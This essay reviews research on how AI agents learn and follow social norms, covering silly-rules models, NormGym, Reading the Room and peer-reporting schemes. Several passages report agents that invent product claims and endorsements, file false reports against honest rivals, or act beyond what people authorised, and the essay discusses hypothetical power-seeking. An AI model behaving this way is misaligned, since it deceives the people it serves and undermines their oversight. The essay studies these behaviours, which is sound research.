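A recent experiment shows how useful people's interactions can be as evidence of norms. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 participants played a simple game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gets another 50. If they collide, both lose their points, and the driver loses a further 100 and the pedestrian a further 150. A round takes about six seconds, so the players have little time to think.

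The researchers collected 3,456 rounds between human players and sorted them by the two players' combined score. They then looked for differences between the rounds that went well and those that went badly, and found three:

- In good rounds, it soon became clear who would cross first. Yang and her co-workers measured this with entropy, which is high when several outcomes seem equally likely. If "pedestrian first", "vehicle first" and "collision" each have a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If one of them has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each, it is 0.16.
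- One player went ahead while the other gave way. The researchers expressed each player's regard for the other's progress as an angle, from 0° for complete selfishness to 90° for complete altruism. The two angles added up to about 90° in good rounds, to less when both players raced and to more when both held back.
- The player with the better starting position or speed usually went first. When neither had an advantage, it was more often the vehicle, perhaps because the pedestrian had more to lose in a collision.

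Yang and her co-workers added these principles to the instructions for five language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini. Given only a neutral description of the game, four of the models had a higher predicted risk of collision than humans, while GPT-5.4-Mini was safer but too hesitant. Given the principles, three models became safer than humans and still crossed first about as often.

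These were short tests against recordings of people, who could not react to the model. The language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to copy DeepSeek's decisions and had people play against those. The program based on the principles earned almost four times the combined score of the one based on the neutral description, and 43% more than pairs of humans did. People who played with it also scored better than those who played with any other program.

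The fourfold improvement overstates how much the principles mattered, because the neutral program was very poor. The three principles scored only 12% higher on the combined measure than a program based on a simple instruction to value safety over crossing first. That simpler program must therefore have beaten human pairs by about 28%.

The researchers also trained four other programs to imitate the human rounds directly, and none did as well as the one with the principles. The program trained only on the best rounds did worse than those also trained on poor ones, apparently because it never learned how to recover when both players hesitated or both sped up. Scobee and Sastry's method, by contrast, needs examples without any violations.

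The principles also had to be used together. A program playing against an exact copy of itself did badly unless it considered who had the advantage, because the two copies otherwise had no good way to decide which should yield.

Yang and colleagues chose what to measure, identified the three patterns and wrote them down for the models, so a machine did not discover these principles by itself. They also judged success by points in a game they had designed, not by whether people found the behaviour acceptable. The players controlled their speed with two keys and didn't know who their partner was, so they couldn't wave someone across, shout at a driver who pushed in or refuse to play with that driver again. A machine could learn from these rounds who usually goes first, but not how people treat someone who goes out of turn.

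## Learning norms from enforcement, and how current models do

When someone goes out of turn, a machine can learn the norm, and whether the group still enforces it, from how other people react. But serious violations are rare, so a newcomer may wait a long time to see one punished. In November 2018, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published a model in which groups get much of this information from rules that seem to serve no purpose.

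### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues call a rule important if other people directly benefit when someone follows it, as they do when a driver keeps to the speed limit. A silly rule is one that a group enforces even though following it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Such a rule may still mean a great deal to the group. Mourners may be offended by a man who wears a bright yellow suit to a funeral, and avoid him, even though the suit doesn't directly harm them.

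The main example in *Legible Normativity* comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, and they smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, including the feathers. On nine trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that made arrows efficiently would probably not smoke the feathers. One Awá man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The other men mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. The mockery is better evidence of a norm than the arrows themselves.

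### What silly rules reveal about enforcement

The group in the model has no police or courts. In each interaction, two members meet at random, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations they witness. They make this known to others, which slightly lowers their own score. The outsider follows the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider follows it and loses 1 point when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points.

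Members know all the rules but not how many other members are punishers. They estimate this from the bystanders they have met, and they can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero. If signalling doesn't reduce their payoff, membership is worthwhile when more than half of the members are punishers. An interaction over a silly rule shows a member whether one more bystander is a punisher, without the risk of becoming a real victim.

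Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that silly interactions take place in addition to the important ones. They prove that, when signalling doesn't reduce payoffs, the benefit a member would get from being told the exact share of punishers approaches zero as the share of silly interactions approaches 100%. This is because the member has already learned that share from the silly interactions.

The proof considers a member who stays for a fixed number of interactions and then decides once and for all whether to leave. If d is the share of silly interactions, the member stays for 1/√(1 − d) of them and can expect this many important ones:

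(1 − d) × 1/√(1 − d) = √(1 − d)

When 99% of interactions are silly, the member stays for 10 interactions and expects 0.1 of them to be important. At 99.99%, the member stays for 100 and expects only 0.01 to be important. As d increases, the member meets more bystanders and takes less risk.

Real punishers lose something by punishing, so the researchers also simulated groups of 100 members, 60% of them punishers, with this loss included. When members were already confident about the share of punishers, silly rules only did harm. If nine out of ten interactions are silly and a punisher loses 0.02 points by signalling in each interaction, the punisher loses 0.2 points for every important one. But an important interaction is worth only 0.1 points on average, because a member is the victim half the time and then gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With a signalling loss of this size, groups with many silly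 rules collapsed quickly.

Silly rules helped when signalling required little of members and members had become unsure of each other. In one test, members still expected 60% of the others to be punishers, but they were only as confident as if they had met two bystanders instead of fifty. A single bystander who failed to punish then lowered their estimate to 40%, instead of 59%. Members might therefore leave after a little bad luck, even though nothing was wrong with the group. About three quarters of the groups in which 90% of interactions involved silly rules lasted through 250 important interactions, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, so that members were better off leaving, the groups with many silly rules broke up faster.

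These results depend on the assumption that a punisher punishes every kind of violation. In a village where people complain about the wrong hat but ignore theft, a newcomer who heard the complaints could wrongly conclude that theft is punished too. We would need evidence from real communities, not just simulations, to know how closely the enforcement of trivial rules predicts the enforcement of serious ones.

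If enforcement of silly rules is closely related to enforcement of important ones, silly rules partly make up for the rarity of serious violations. A machine could learn from everyday reactions to clothing and greetings that a group's members punish violations. It would have to learn in some other way what the important prohibitions are.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes a machine could make if it didn't distinguish silly rules from important ones. It might expect both kinds to vary equally from place to place. But dress codes can change for any reason or none, while rules against dangerous driving should differ only where circumstances differ. It might also treat every rule it saw enforced as equally important. This would work on an ordinary day but not in an emergency, when it might have to choose between taking off its shoes at the temple door and carrying someone out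 of a fire.

They also wonder what happens when many machines join a group and ignore its silly rules. If self-driving cars never react to minor discourtesies, human drivers have fewer chances to see that others still care about the rules. But if the cars enforce these rules, they may change what the rules mean to people. The paper leaves both questions open.

### Agents that learn to punish

The members of these simulated groups knew the rules and how to punish from the start. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied agents that had to learn almost everything by trial and error, including how to move around. The agents collect berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps later, and from then on each berry is worth 1 point. By then the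 agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is very hard to work out which one was poisonous.

Agents can fire a beam that takes 20 points from them and 35 from their target. In some groups the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats it appears to the others in a different colour, and anyone who then hits it with the beam receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In other groups, one harmless berry is also taboo. The agents can tell the important taboo from the silly one only by working out the effects of the poison.

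Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with a taboo first learned not to fire at innocent agents, then became good at hitting agents that had broken the taboo, and only then started to avoid the taboo berries. This order makes sense because an agent has no reason to respect a taboo until others can enforce it.

Groups that also had the silly taboo broke the rules more often at first, since there were twice as many ways to break them. Later they ate fewer taboo berries than groups with only the important taboo, and they avoided the poison better throughout. Köster and colleagues think the agents benefited from more practice at punishing. Punishing someone for eating a harmless berry takes the same skills as punishing someone for eating a poisonous one. Some groups with one taboo also went back to firing at innocent agents, which didn't happen in groups with two.

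The silly taboo increased the groups' total scores only in the middle of training. Each correct punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, so the silly taboo reduces the score once the agents know how to enforce the useful one. The benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

The experiment provides limited evidence about the voluntary punishment that the 2018 model assumes. The game marks offenders and rewards agents for punishing them, whereas punishing in the model leaves the punisher worse off. The agents also did not choose which berries were taboo. Köster and colleagues did not show how the norms themselves emerge, which they call a clear limitation.

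They also mention a case that complicates the advice to compromise on silly rules first. Some groups in Latin America add ash to the pot when they cook maize, and usually explain this only as a tradition. But the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. A machine that dropped every custom nobody could justify would drop this one too.

### Why researchers test models on invented norms

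Köster's agents started with no knowledge, while a language model was trained on many texts that describe queues, funerals and table manners. If it joins the back of a queue in a simulated bank, it may be repeating what was in those texts. Such a test would show that the model knows a common norm, but not that it has normative competence, the ability to learn from interaction which norms a group enforces and to adjust to them.

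Researchers therefore invent norms that a model is unlikely to have seen. Silly rules suit this purpose because a model can't infer them from what would be useful. Two 2026 papers take this approach. Gillian Hadfield is an author of both, so they are not entirely independent tests of her ideas.

### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated café with other agents, all of them simple programs. The newcomer has a task, such as ordering at the counter, then leaving. The community has a hidden norm, drawn from a set of 50. Some norms restrict where agents may go, for example by requiring everyone to leave through the left door. Others allow movement only on even-numbered turns, make the queue follow a zigzag, or assign each exit to agents with a particular shirt colour.

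Agents can break the norm, but a red X then appears on the offender for one step. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm and keeps breaking it, so the newcomer can learn from the sanctions that agent receives as well as from its own. After every step, the model writes down its current guess about the norm and how confident it is.

This continues for 200 steps. The researchers then hold the model's last guess fixed and give it new tasks, three in the same café and three in a place it hasn't seen, such as a library or a pharmacy. In each task, the shortest route would break the norm. The model succeeds only if it completes the task without any violations.

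| | Success in the café | Success in an unseen place | Share of goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

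The large models could nearly always get to the counter and out of the door. GPT-5.6 Sol could also follow most of the norms when the researchers told it what they were, so its main difficulty was learning them. Success fell only slightly in places the models had not seen before, which suggests that they had usually learned something more general than a safe route through one café.

Humans score far above the best model, but Li and colleagues report the best human performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so there were about four attempts per norm. If each attempt either succeeded completely or failed, with a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The real average could be much higher than 41%, but we can't conclude from the published figure that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5. The researchers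 say they included people only to check that the tasks were solvable.

They also trained simpler programs by trial and error, using a million steps for each norm. One of these reached all its goals in the café when violations and collisions carried no penalty. With penalties for both, it reached only 10.7%, apparently because it had learned to stand still. It waited on more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of the test episodes it did nothing else. A program can obey a prohibition by doing nothing, so the test counts a success only when the newcomer also completes its task.

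### What the models learned from

The models' guesses improved quickly over about the first 50 steps, then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. Guesses improved most after a model's own violation, less after another agent's, and hardly at all after other agents behaved acceptably.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. Since this community sanctions every violation immediately, any one of these moves was enough to refute the rule. The model dropped the rule only when it was itself sanctioned for a move that the rule allowed or did not explain.

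This is a serious weakness when mistakes can do serious harm. A new employee at a chemical plant can learn not to open a valve by seeing a colleague reprimanded for it, without having to open it first. Most of the human participants, by contrast, said they had relied mainly on watching others or equally on others' violations and their own. The Bayesian learner among the apple-gatherers also learned from what others did, but its designers had given it a list of possible norms to choose from, while the language models had to generate the possibilities themselves.

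The models' final guesses often contained rules that didn't exist. About 43% of Claude Opus 5's guessed rules were spurious, and another 29% only restated the instructions. In one case it worked out that the queue bent to the left, but also made up an exit route and several areas to keep out of. The percentages are approximate because another language model classified the rules.

Li and colleagues then tried to train the missing ability into a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 norms for training and keeping 17 for the test. The best method trained the model both to choose acceptable actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were acceptable. It raised success on the 17 unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes). Training on judgments alone raised the model's accuracy on those judgments from 53% to 80% but produced no successes in the full test.

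Even the best of the trained models hardly revised its guesses after watching others. The unfamiliar norms also came from the same families as those used in training, so a model trained on one queue shape was tested on another. A larger model might give a different result, but this one gives little reason to think that practice on many norms is enough to produce a general ability to learn them.

### Copying habits along with norms

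NormGym's sanctions are unusually informative because the red X shows exactly who did something wrong and when. People often respond to a violation with silence or avoidance, so the offender has to guess the reason. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested models with indirect sanctions like these in *Reading the Room*.

In their experiment, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, joins two established members of a group that discusses difficult multiple-choice questions. Each member gives an answer with its reasoning, reads what the others wrote and then answers again. The newcomer does better when it can see the others' reasoning, but the established members share theirs only if the newcomer's message follows the group's norm. Otherwise they send "No response." The 48 norms include adding a musical note, opening with the invented word "gramblix", and writing "velmish" in place of "a".

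A newcomer that only had a record of its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when a Claude Sonnet model took its place. The researchers therefore added what they call a normative module, a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They compared four versions:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble those of the established members, without stating any rule.
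- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in words and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with those for which the newcomer was refused an answer.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each member seems to expect and revises it after each discussion.

All four could help, but Direct Edit had the best average, following the norm 61% of the time. This does not quite fit the idea of normative competence, since Direct Edit never has to identify a norm. Results also depended on which model did the editing. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano averaged about half that.

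Some failures had little to do with understanding the group. The modules followed norms that set a minimum count for a word 42% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time. A model may have understood an exact-count norm and miscounted. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a norm to open with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but a norm to open with "zorbax", also invented, only 1.6% of the time. The two norms are equally simple, so the difference probably comes from how the model handles particular words.

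Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that the group didn't enforce. For example, one member might write entirely in lower case, while the norm was to include a smiley face. The modules that were best at following the norm also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was that messages must contain a certain symbol, but a module inferred that they must also contain a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

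Copying everything can be reasonable. If it is unclear which feature of a message gets a newcomer an answer, and adding a triangle has no downside, the newcomer may as well add it. Children also copy useless steps, which may help them learn conventions. The researchers therefore gave copying a downside by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the members habits that used up many of these, such as opening with a sonnet or writing a sentence for every letter of the alphabet. Both the newcomer and its module were given the limit.

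A newcomer that could tell norms from habits would have dropped the sonnet. But its accuracy on the questions and its success in following norms both fell sharply with nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best at following norms, both fell by more than half. The fall was greatest for the combinations that had copied the most habits before, so Wynn and colleagues conclude that these combinations kept copying. They contrast this with research on preschool children, who copied unnecessary actions less when doing so had a material cost.

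### Why NormGym's check had a better result

Li and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant habits would mislead a model. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, which each forbade a particular door. For one of these, it took the other agents' habit of pausing after each move as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

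The two results are less contradictory than they seem. NormGym's check used a much stronger model than the ones that edited messages in the debates, and tested it only on norms it already handled perfectly. A red X also marks a particular move, while "No response" could be a reaction to anything in a message.

They also measured different things. Wynn and her co-workers counted how often the newcomer copied a habit, while the NormGym check counted how often it completed its task without breaking the norm. A model that copied the pauses could still succeed in the NormGym check if it had enough time. For the norms about movement, the habit was to leave through the same door, but the newcomer had been assigned a door and would have failed its task by copying the others. So the check shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can often find a norm despite a distraction, but not that it ignores the distraction. A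 fairer comparison would use the same models in both settings and make copying the habit hurt the newcomer's performance in both.

The claim in *Reading the Room* that models need a dedicated module to learn norms has a similar problem. NormGym's models sometimes did well without one, but they had to state and revise a guess about the norm at every step, which may have partly served the same purpose.

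### Knowing a norm and obeying it

In NormGym, a violation deducts 20 points and each of the two goals is worth 10, so one violation cancels everything a model can earn. A model trying to score well therefore never has a reason to break a norm it knows. This is sensible in a test of learning, but it means that GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.7% success rate when told the norm is little evidence of what it would do if it could gain 30 points from a violation.

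In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, agents did have something to gain, because they competed for attention on social media, for users of a chatbot service, or for fish in a shared lake. Their instructions stated the norms in plain language, so they didn't have to infer them. Half of the agents in the main experiments came from a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code, unrelated to marketing or fishing. These agents broke the norms much more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code. Some invented claims about their products or made up endorsements from users.

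In 2026, AI developers also reported cases in which their agents had acted beyond what people had authorised. In such cases, the agent may have misunderstood its limits or disregarded them. Better learning from sanctions could help with misunderstanding. An agent that disregards its limits needs some reason to keep to them, or people need a way to stop it.

### When agents enforce the norms

Ye and Steinhardt looked for a way to stop such agents without monitoring each one. They let agents report each other, and at first removed any agent after a single report. In the social media and chatbot settings, the agents that broke norms soon filed many false reports against their competitors, and honest agents were removed almost as fast as dishonest ones. Nobody had trained them to do this. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because an agent that takes too many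 fish harms everyone else at the lake.

A small language model can check each report before any agent is removed. This helped in all 12 combinations of setting and type of dishonest agent that the researchers tried, but agents could still file false reports without risk to themselves. Removing agents whose reports turned out to be false worked very well against those explicitly instructed to abuse the system. But it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake, and in one combination it did worse than removing agents at random.

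The most dependable method gives each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + accurate reports) ÷ (3 + accurate reports + penalty for false reports)

In a simple version, the penalty is the number of false reports. In the better version, each false report adds more to the penalty than the one before, so the first might add 3, the second 6 and the third 9.

| Reports an agent has filed | Reliability with equal penalties | Reliability with growing penalties |
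|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| 1 false | 50% | 33% |
| 3 false | 33% | 10% |
| 10 accurate and 10 false | 52% | 7% |

Growing penalties prevent an agent from keeping a moderate score indefinitely by mixing true reports with false ones, as it could with equal penalties. The system checks a suspect only when the combined reliability of the agents that have reported it reaches 67%. One report from a new agent is enough, but it would take ten reports from agents like the one in the last row. The version with growing penalties was the best or second-best method in 11 of the 12 combinations.

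The method needs a history of reports, so it suits repeated offences such as misleading posts better than a single disastrous act. It also depends on the model that checks the reports, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that tried to deceive that model directly.

False reports also make norms harder to learn. In NormGym, the models learned little from the sanctions others received, even though every sanction is deserved. In a community like the social media one under the first system, a newcomer would see honest agents removed nearly as often as dishonest ones and might conclude that honesty was against the rules. The newcomer would have to work out whose accusations to believe before it could learn the norm from them.

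## When norms meet new situations

From a group's norms, a machine can learn how the group treats its members' current actions. Powerful AI would make new actions possible, and Shah listed this among the problems with his own proposal. Tests such as NormGym hardly address this problem, because the unfamiliar places in NormGym had the same hidden norm as the café where the model learned it. In harder cases, the group has no settled answer, or has one that its members would reject if they thought about it.

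### A robot outside a burning flat

In the case of the burning flat, a robot won't enter because nobody has invited it in. Shah answered that a machine would have to infer the actual norms from what people do and say.

The robot might begin with two readings of the norm. Under the literal reading, nobody may ever enter a home uninvited. Under the looser one, people may also enter when the person inside would obviously want them to. The robot initially treats the literal reading as nine times as likely. Then it learns that a firefighter broke down a door and the neighbours thanked her. If the probability of thanks is 5% under the literal reading and 90% under the looser one, this evidence multiplies the odds of the looser reading by 18, from 1:9 to 2:1. A second similar case raises the odds to 36:1, a probability of about 97%.

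Shah's reply works well here because people have always rescued each other from fires and have written about it at length. It helps less with cases unlike anything people have reacted to.

A norm against entering may also conflict with a duty to help. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) describe a similar conflict over opening a fire hydrant during a severe drought. Someone may want to put out a fire or cool children down in a heat wave, but either use may break the emergency limits on water. The order in which people do things can show which norm they put first. But behaviour can mislead an observer, because people may follow the same norm in different ways. When someone is in pain, one bystander may call a nurse while another holds the person's hand.

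Conflicts between norms can leave a machine that treats them as constraints with no permitted plan, as when going into the flat breaks one norm and staying outside breaks another. Designers could give each norm a weight and have the machine pick the plan with the smallest total violation. But if the machine also weighs violations against its task reward, it will break any norm for a large enough reward.

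One compromise is to use the weights only when every available plan breaks some norm. On an ordinary day, the robot stays out of other people's homes, whatever it might gain by going in. During the fire, it compares the two violations and goes in. Whether this works depends on how broadly designers state the duties. Someone somewhere always needs help, so a robot with a duty to help everyone would always face a conflict and could break smaller norms at any time.

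Arnold and colleagues also want a machine to represent its norms explicitly, so that people can see what it was trying to do and correct it. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* adds that a system that has only learned which actions to choose can't represent a conflict between norms, so it can't genuinely explain how it resolved one. Language models can describe a conflict in words, but their explanation may not match what produced the choice.

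### Norms that rely on human limits

Some norms, such as the one that encourages everyone to say interesting things, are safe only because people can't do very much. Shah treated this as another case of technology changing faster than norms.

The two problems differ, though, in how easy they are to notice. When small drones first flew over people's gardens, the neighbours could see that something new had arrived and start arguing about it. A machine with superhuman skill may instead do something that an existing norm clearly permits. For example, most towns think well of residents who write to their councillor, and a keen resident might send a letter a week. An AI system could send 50,000 different, polite letters overnight. No single letter would break the norm, so the system would have no obvious reason to ask anyone first.

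A critic raised a similar objection after a 2022 talk by Tan Zhi-Xuan, who co-developed the apple-gathering agents. Zhi-Xuan had argued that AI systems should comply with norms that society chooses for their roles. The critic replied that rules work among humans because humans share habits, morals and limitations, and that the same rules would probably fail in a society of octopuses, even if the octopuses had studied humans carefully. The critic gave the example of lobbying, where the norms may assume a balance between some people's power to persuade and other people's power to resist, and AI could upset that balance.

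A machine could be more careful about what it assumes is permitted. Its evidence about letters to councillors comes entirely from people who wrote a few of them, so it has good evidence about sending a few letters but only very weak evidence about sending 50,000. Inverse reward design similarly treats a reward function as evidence about the setting the designer had in mind. A machine that reasoned this way about norms would treat whether its plan is permitted as an open question.

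But very capable systems go beyond the human range in almost everything they do, if only because they are fast, and this is much of the reason for building them. A system that stopped to ask every time it went beyond that range would be useless. To be useful, it would have to work out that checking 50,000 invoices overnight is fine but sending 50,000 letters may not be. Shah's reply doesn't explain how it could do this. The system seems to need some idea of what the norm is for.

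### Letter and spirit

Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that earlier work on machine ethics neglected the spirit of norms, which a rigid reading often misses. For example, a sign in a hospital ward may ask visitors to be quiet. A visitor who shouts because a patient is about to fall out of bed breaks the letter of the rule but respects its spirit. Someone who silently projects a film onto the ceiling at three in the morning follows the letter but violates the spirit. Arnold and Scheutz think that techniques that rely only on data, such as reinforcement learning, are inadequate for robots that deal with people in real time, so they propose combining them with common-sense inference.

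This is a difficulty for Shah, because common sense about the purpose of a norm looks a lot like knowledge of what people value. The discussion after Zhi-Xuan's talk was mostly about this problem. Zhi-Xuan had distinguished three levels of compliance. Mere compliance means keeping to the terms people have stated. Wilful compliance also includes inferring the terms they left unstated, as the worker does when she walks round the vase. Enlightened compliance means following the principles behind the norms, which may involve revising the norms.

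The critic thought that anything short of enlightened compliance would be awful, and that a system that took norms literally would behave like a pedantic lawyer. But the critic also thought that a system that understood the spirit of the norms would do basically the same computations as one that had learned human values, so calling it norm following would change very little.

Zhi-Xuan agreed that literal interpretation isn't enough. A system should consider several possible readings of a norm, give each a probability, and remain uncertain about which terms are missing. But Zhi-Xuan expected wilful compliance to achieve more than the critic did. Almost every use of AI would carry restrictions on seeking power that depend on the system's role. A firm that installs a bookkeeping system, for instance, doesn't have to tell it not to buy a bank. A machine could learn these restrictions as implied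 terms without learning everybody's preferences.

An AI system could learn norms partly from how people behave and what they condemn, and partly by asking what would happen if everyone did the same thing. Philosophers call the second method universalisation, and Zhi-Xuan cited work by Sydney Levine and her colleagues in which a mathematical model of such reasoning predicted ordinary people's moral judgments. Universalisation is promising for new situations because it can produce an answer where no norm exists yet. For example, a delivery robot might discover that it can ask the town's traffic lights to turn green. This would save it ten minutes a day if no other robot did it, but if all 500 delivery robots did, the lights would change constantly and every robot would arrive later than before. The robot can work out from its own interests that the practice is bad, without knowing what anyone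 else wants.

Zhi-Xuan conjectured that the same reasoning discourages agents from seeking unlimited power, since a world in which every agent did so would run out of resources or end in destructive conflict. But the argument assumes that the agents are roughly equal in power. If only one system can take over a town's water supply, it could work out what would happen if every system with that ability used it, and conclude that only its own position would change. The result also depends on how the robot describes its action. For example, "ask for a green light when carrying urgent medicine" might pass a test that "ask for a green light" fails.

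Zhi-Xuan replied that the point about octopuses applies strongly only once AI systems run most of the economy. Until then, they will mostly help people with existing tasks, under existing norms or extensions of them, and if this goes well, people will have time to adjust the norms gradually. Zhi-Xuan admitted that this was a big "if". If the change came faster, the objection would be very relevant, though learning people's preferences would be harder still. The reply therefore depends on how quickly companies and governments hand work over to AI, which methods of learning norms cannot control.

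The critic is right that a machine can't follow the spirit of a norm without knowing something about what people value, but it usually needs to know far less than ambitious value learning requires. In the hospital ward, it has to know that quiet helps patients rest and that a fall is worse than a noise, but not what people should want in the distant future. It can also ask people about hard cases. Zhi-Xuan wanted AI systems mostly to suggest changes and point out inconsistencies, and to get consent from the people responsible before acting on a revised norm.

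This defence weakens as situations become stranger. When nobody has judged a similar case and a norm's purposes conflict with each other, working out the spirit of the norm may be nearly the same task as working out what people would want after long reflection, which is the problem Shah had hoped to postpone.

### Learning when no answer is final

Abram Demski's research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, is about how a machine could learn correct behaviour when nothing people give it is completely reliable. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour in general, which is broader than the norms of a particular group. He agrees with Shah that norms come from complex negotiation between people, so a machine shouldn't assume that those norms maximise some set of values.

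His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly even though the people around them make mistakes. Adults can usually tell whether a sentence is right, and they can state some of the rules, but even linguists can't state rules that cover every case. A learner has to draw on the examples, the corrections and the rules without treating any of them as final. The comparison is encouraging for new situations because people constantly say things nobody has said before, and listeners mostly agree on whether the grammar is right. A learner can also become better than its teachers. People would recognise a text with flawless spelling even if everyone they knew made typing errors.

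Demski compares two ways for people to give a machine feedback they aren't sure of. Suppose a supervisor thinks that a robot was probably wrong to enter a room. She could tell it to assign this a 90% probability, which statisticians call a Jeffrey update. Or she could give it virtual evidence, telling it only how strong her evidence is, say nine to one, and the robot would multiply its existing odds by nine.

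| Robot's earlier belief that it was wrong | Belief after a Jeffrey update to 90% | Belief after nine-to-one evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 8% |

With virtual evidence, what the robot already knows still affects its conclusions. If it has observed a hundred people enter the room without complaint, one hasty remark won't reverse its conclusion that entering is allowed.

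Neither method helps when the robot misunderstands what the supervisor means. Demski wants a machine to be able to discover that someone's judgments are worse just before lunch, or that people sometimes use "weird" to mean unusual and sometimes to mean bad. But a machine that reinterprets feedback needs a method for doing so, and its designers may choose a bad one. They could let it learn the method, but then they would have to specify how it learns the method, and so on without end.

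Demski suggests a single learner that handles all these levels at once and applies what it learns at one level to the others. His follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, explains that this sharing is essential because people can comment on only so many levels, and a machine that remained very uncertain about how to learn could hardly learn anything. Demski also wants people to be able to correct a machine's reasoning as well as its answers. A robot might give the right answer because it had worked out what would please its supervisor, and people who corrected only its answers would never discover this.

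Demski's first attempt at such a system builds on the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better plans. A quantilizer needs a way to score plans, a source of fairly safe plans to pick from, and a setting for how selective to be. His system learns all three by using further quantilizers, whose own inputs it learns in the same way.

Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, reports that this attempt does not achieve the reinterpretation of feedback that Demski asks for. The reviewers find none of Demski's suggestions for ending the regress satisfying, but accept that a research agenda may leave its problems open. They also object to the main example, language, because it has no single correct usage. A newspaper report and a novel, for instance, have different standards. This objection matters less for norms, which people expect to differ between groups, than for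 an ideal of correct behaviour in general.

Shah doubted that people could give good feedback at very abstract levels, where they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also thought Demski was asking for more than safety requires, because if a machine had learned a decent notion of being helpful or corrigible, an imperfect way of interpreting feedback would probably be good enough. Demski had set aside the question of whether getting 99% of the way by learning from humans would be enough for safety.

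Grammar is also unusually safe to learn by making mistakes, because listeners notice them at once and they rarely hurt anyone. People can't correct a machine in the same way when its plan does damage they can't see or can't undo. *Learning Normativity* describes well what a machine would need in order to extend norms sensibly, but nobody can yet build the machine from that description.

### Who keeps the norms up to date

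Shah's condition was that norms would have to evolve as fast as the world does. This may not be strict enough, because a group can settle new questions as fast as they arrive and still leave many of them open. If questions arrive at a steady rate,

open questions = new questions per year × years needed to settle each one

A town that faces ten new questions about its norms each year and takes two years to settle each one will have 20 open at any time. If AI raises the number to 40 a year and each still takes two years, the town will have 80 open. To get back to 20, it would have to settle each question within six months. A machine still has to act while a question is open, and one open question may be enough to cause an irreversible mistake.

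Machines also have to keep up when people change their norms. In her ICML talk, Hadfield argued that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient, and that AI systems should be able to adapt as human normative systems change. She said they might need digital institutions to help them interpret how people classify behaviour. One of Shah's readers argued that large, old or diverse groups don't have one stable set of norms, so a machine must first work out where one group ends and another begins. Shah agreed that norms vary across time and place, but he doesn't say in his essay who should update them.

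If ordinary people set new norms through their everyday reactions, they have to see what the machines are doing and have time to form an opinion. Legislatures can act deliberately, but they are often slow. AI systems could speed up the process by finding rules that contradict each other, collecting opinions and drafting proposals. But a system that helps to write its own norms could write loopholes into them. Some people who want AI to learn from law have therefore proposed that only humans should make laws. This would keep the norms independent of the machines, but people would still have to settle every question at human speed.

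AI systems may also change norms without anybody deciding they should. People tend to treat common behaviour as acceptable, and if machines write most of the letters or drive most of the cars, what they do will be common. A machine that kept learning from what it saw would then be learning partly from similar machines. If they all made the same mistake often enough, that mistake might come to look like the norm.

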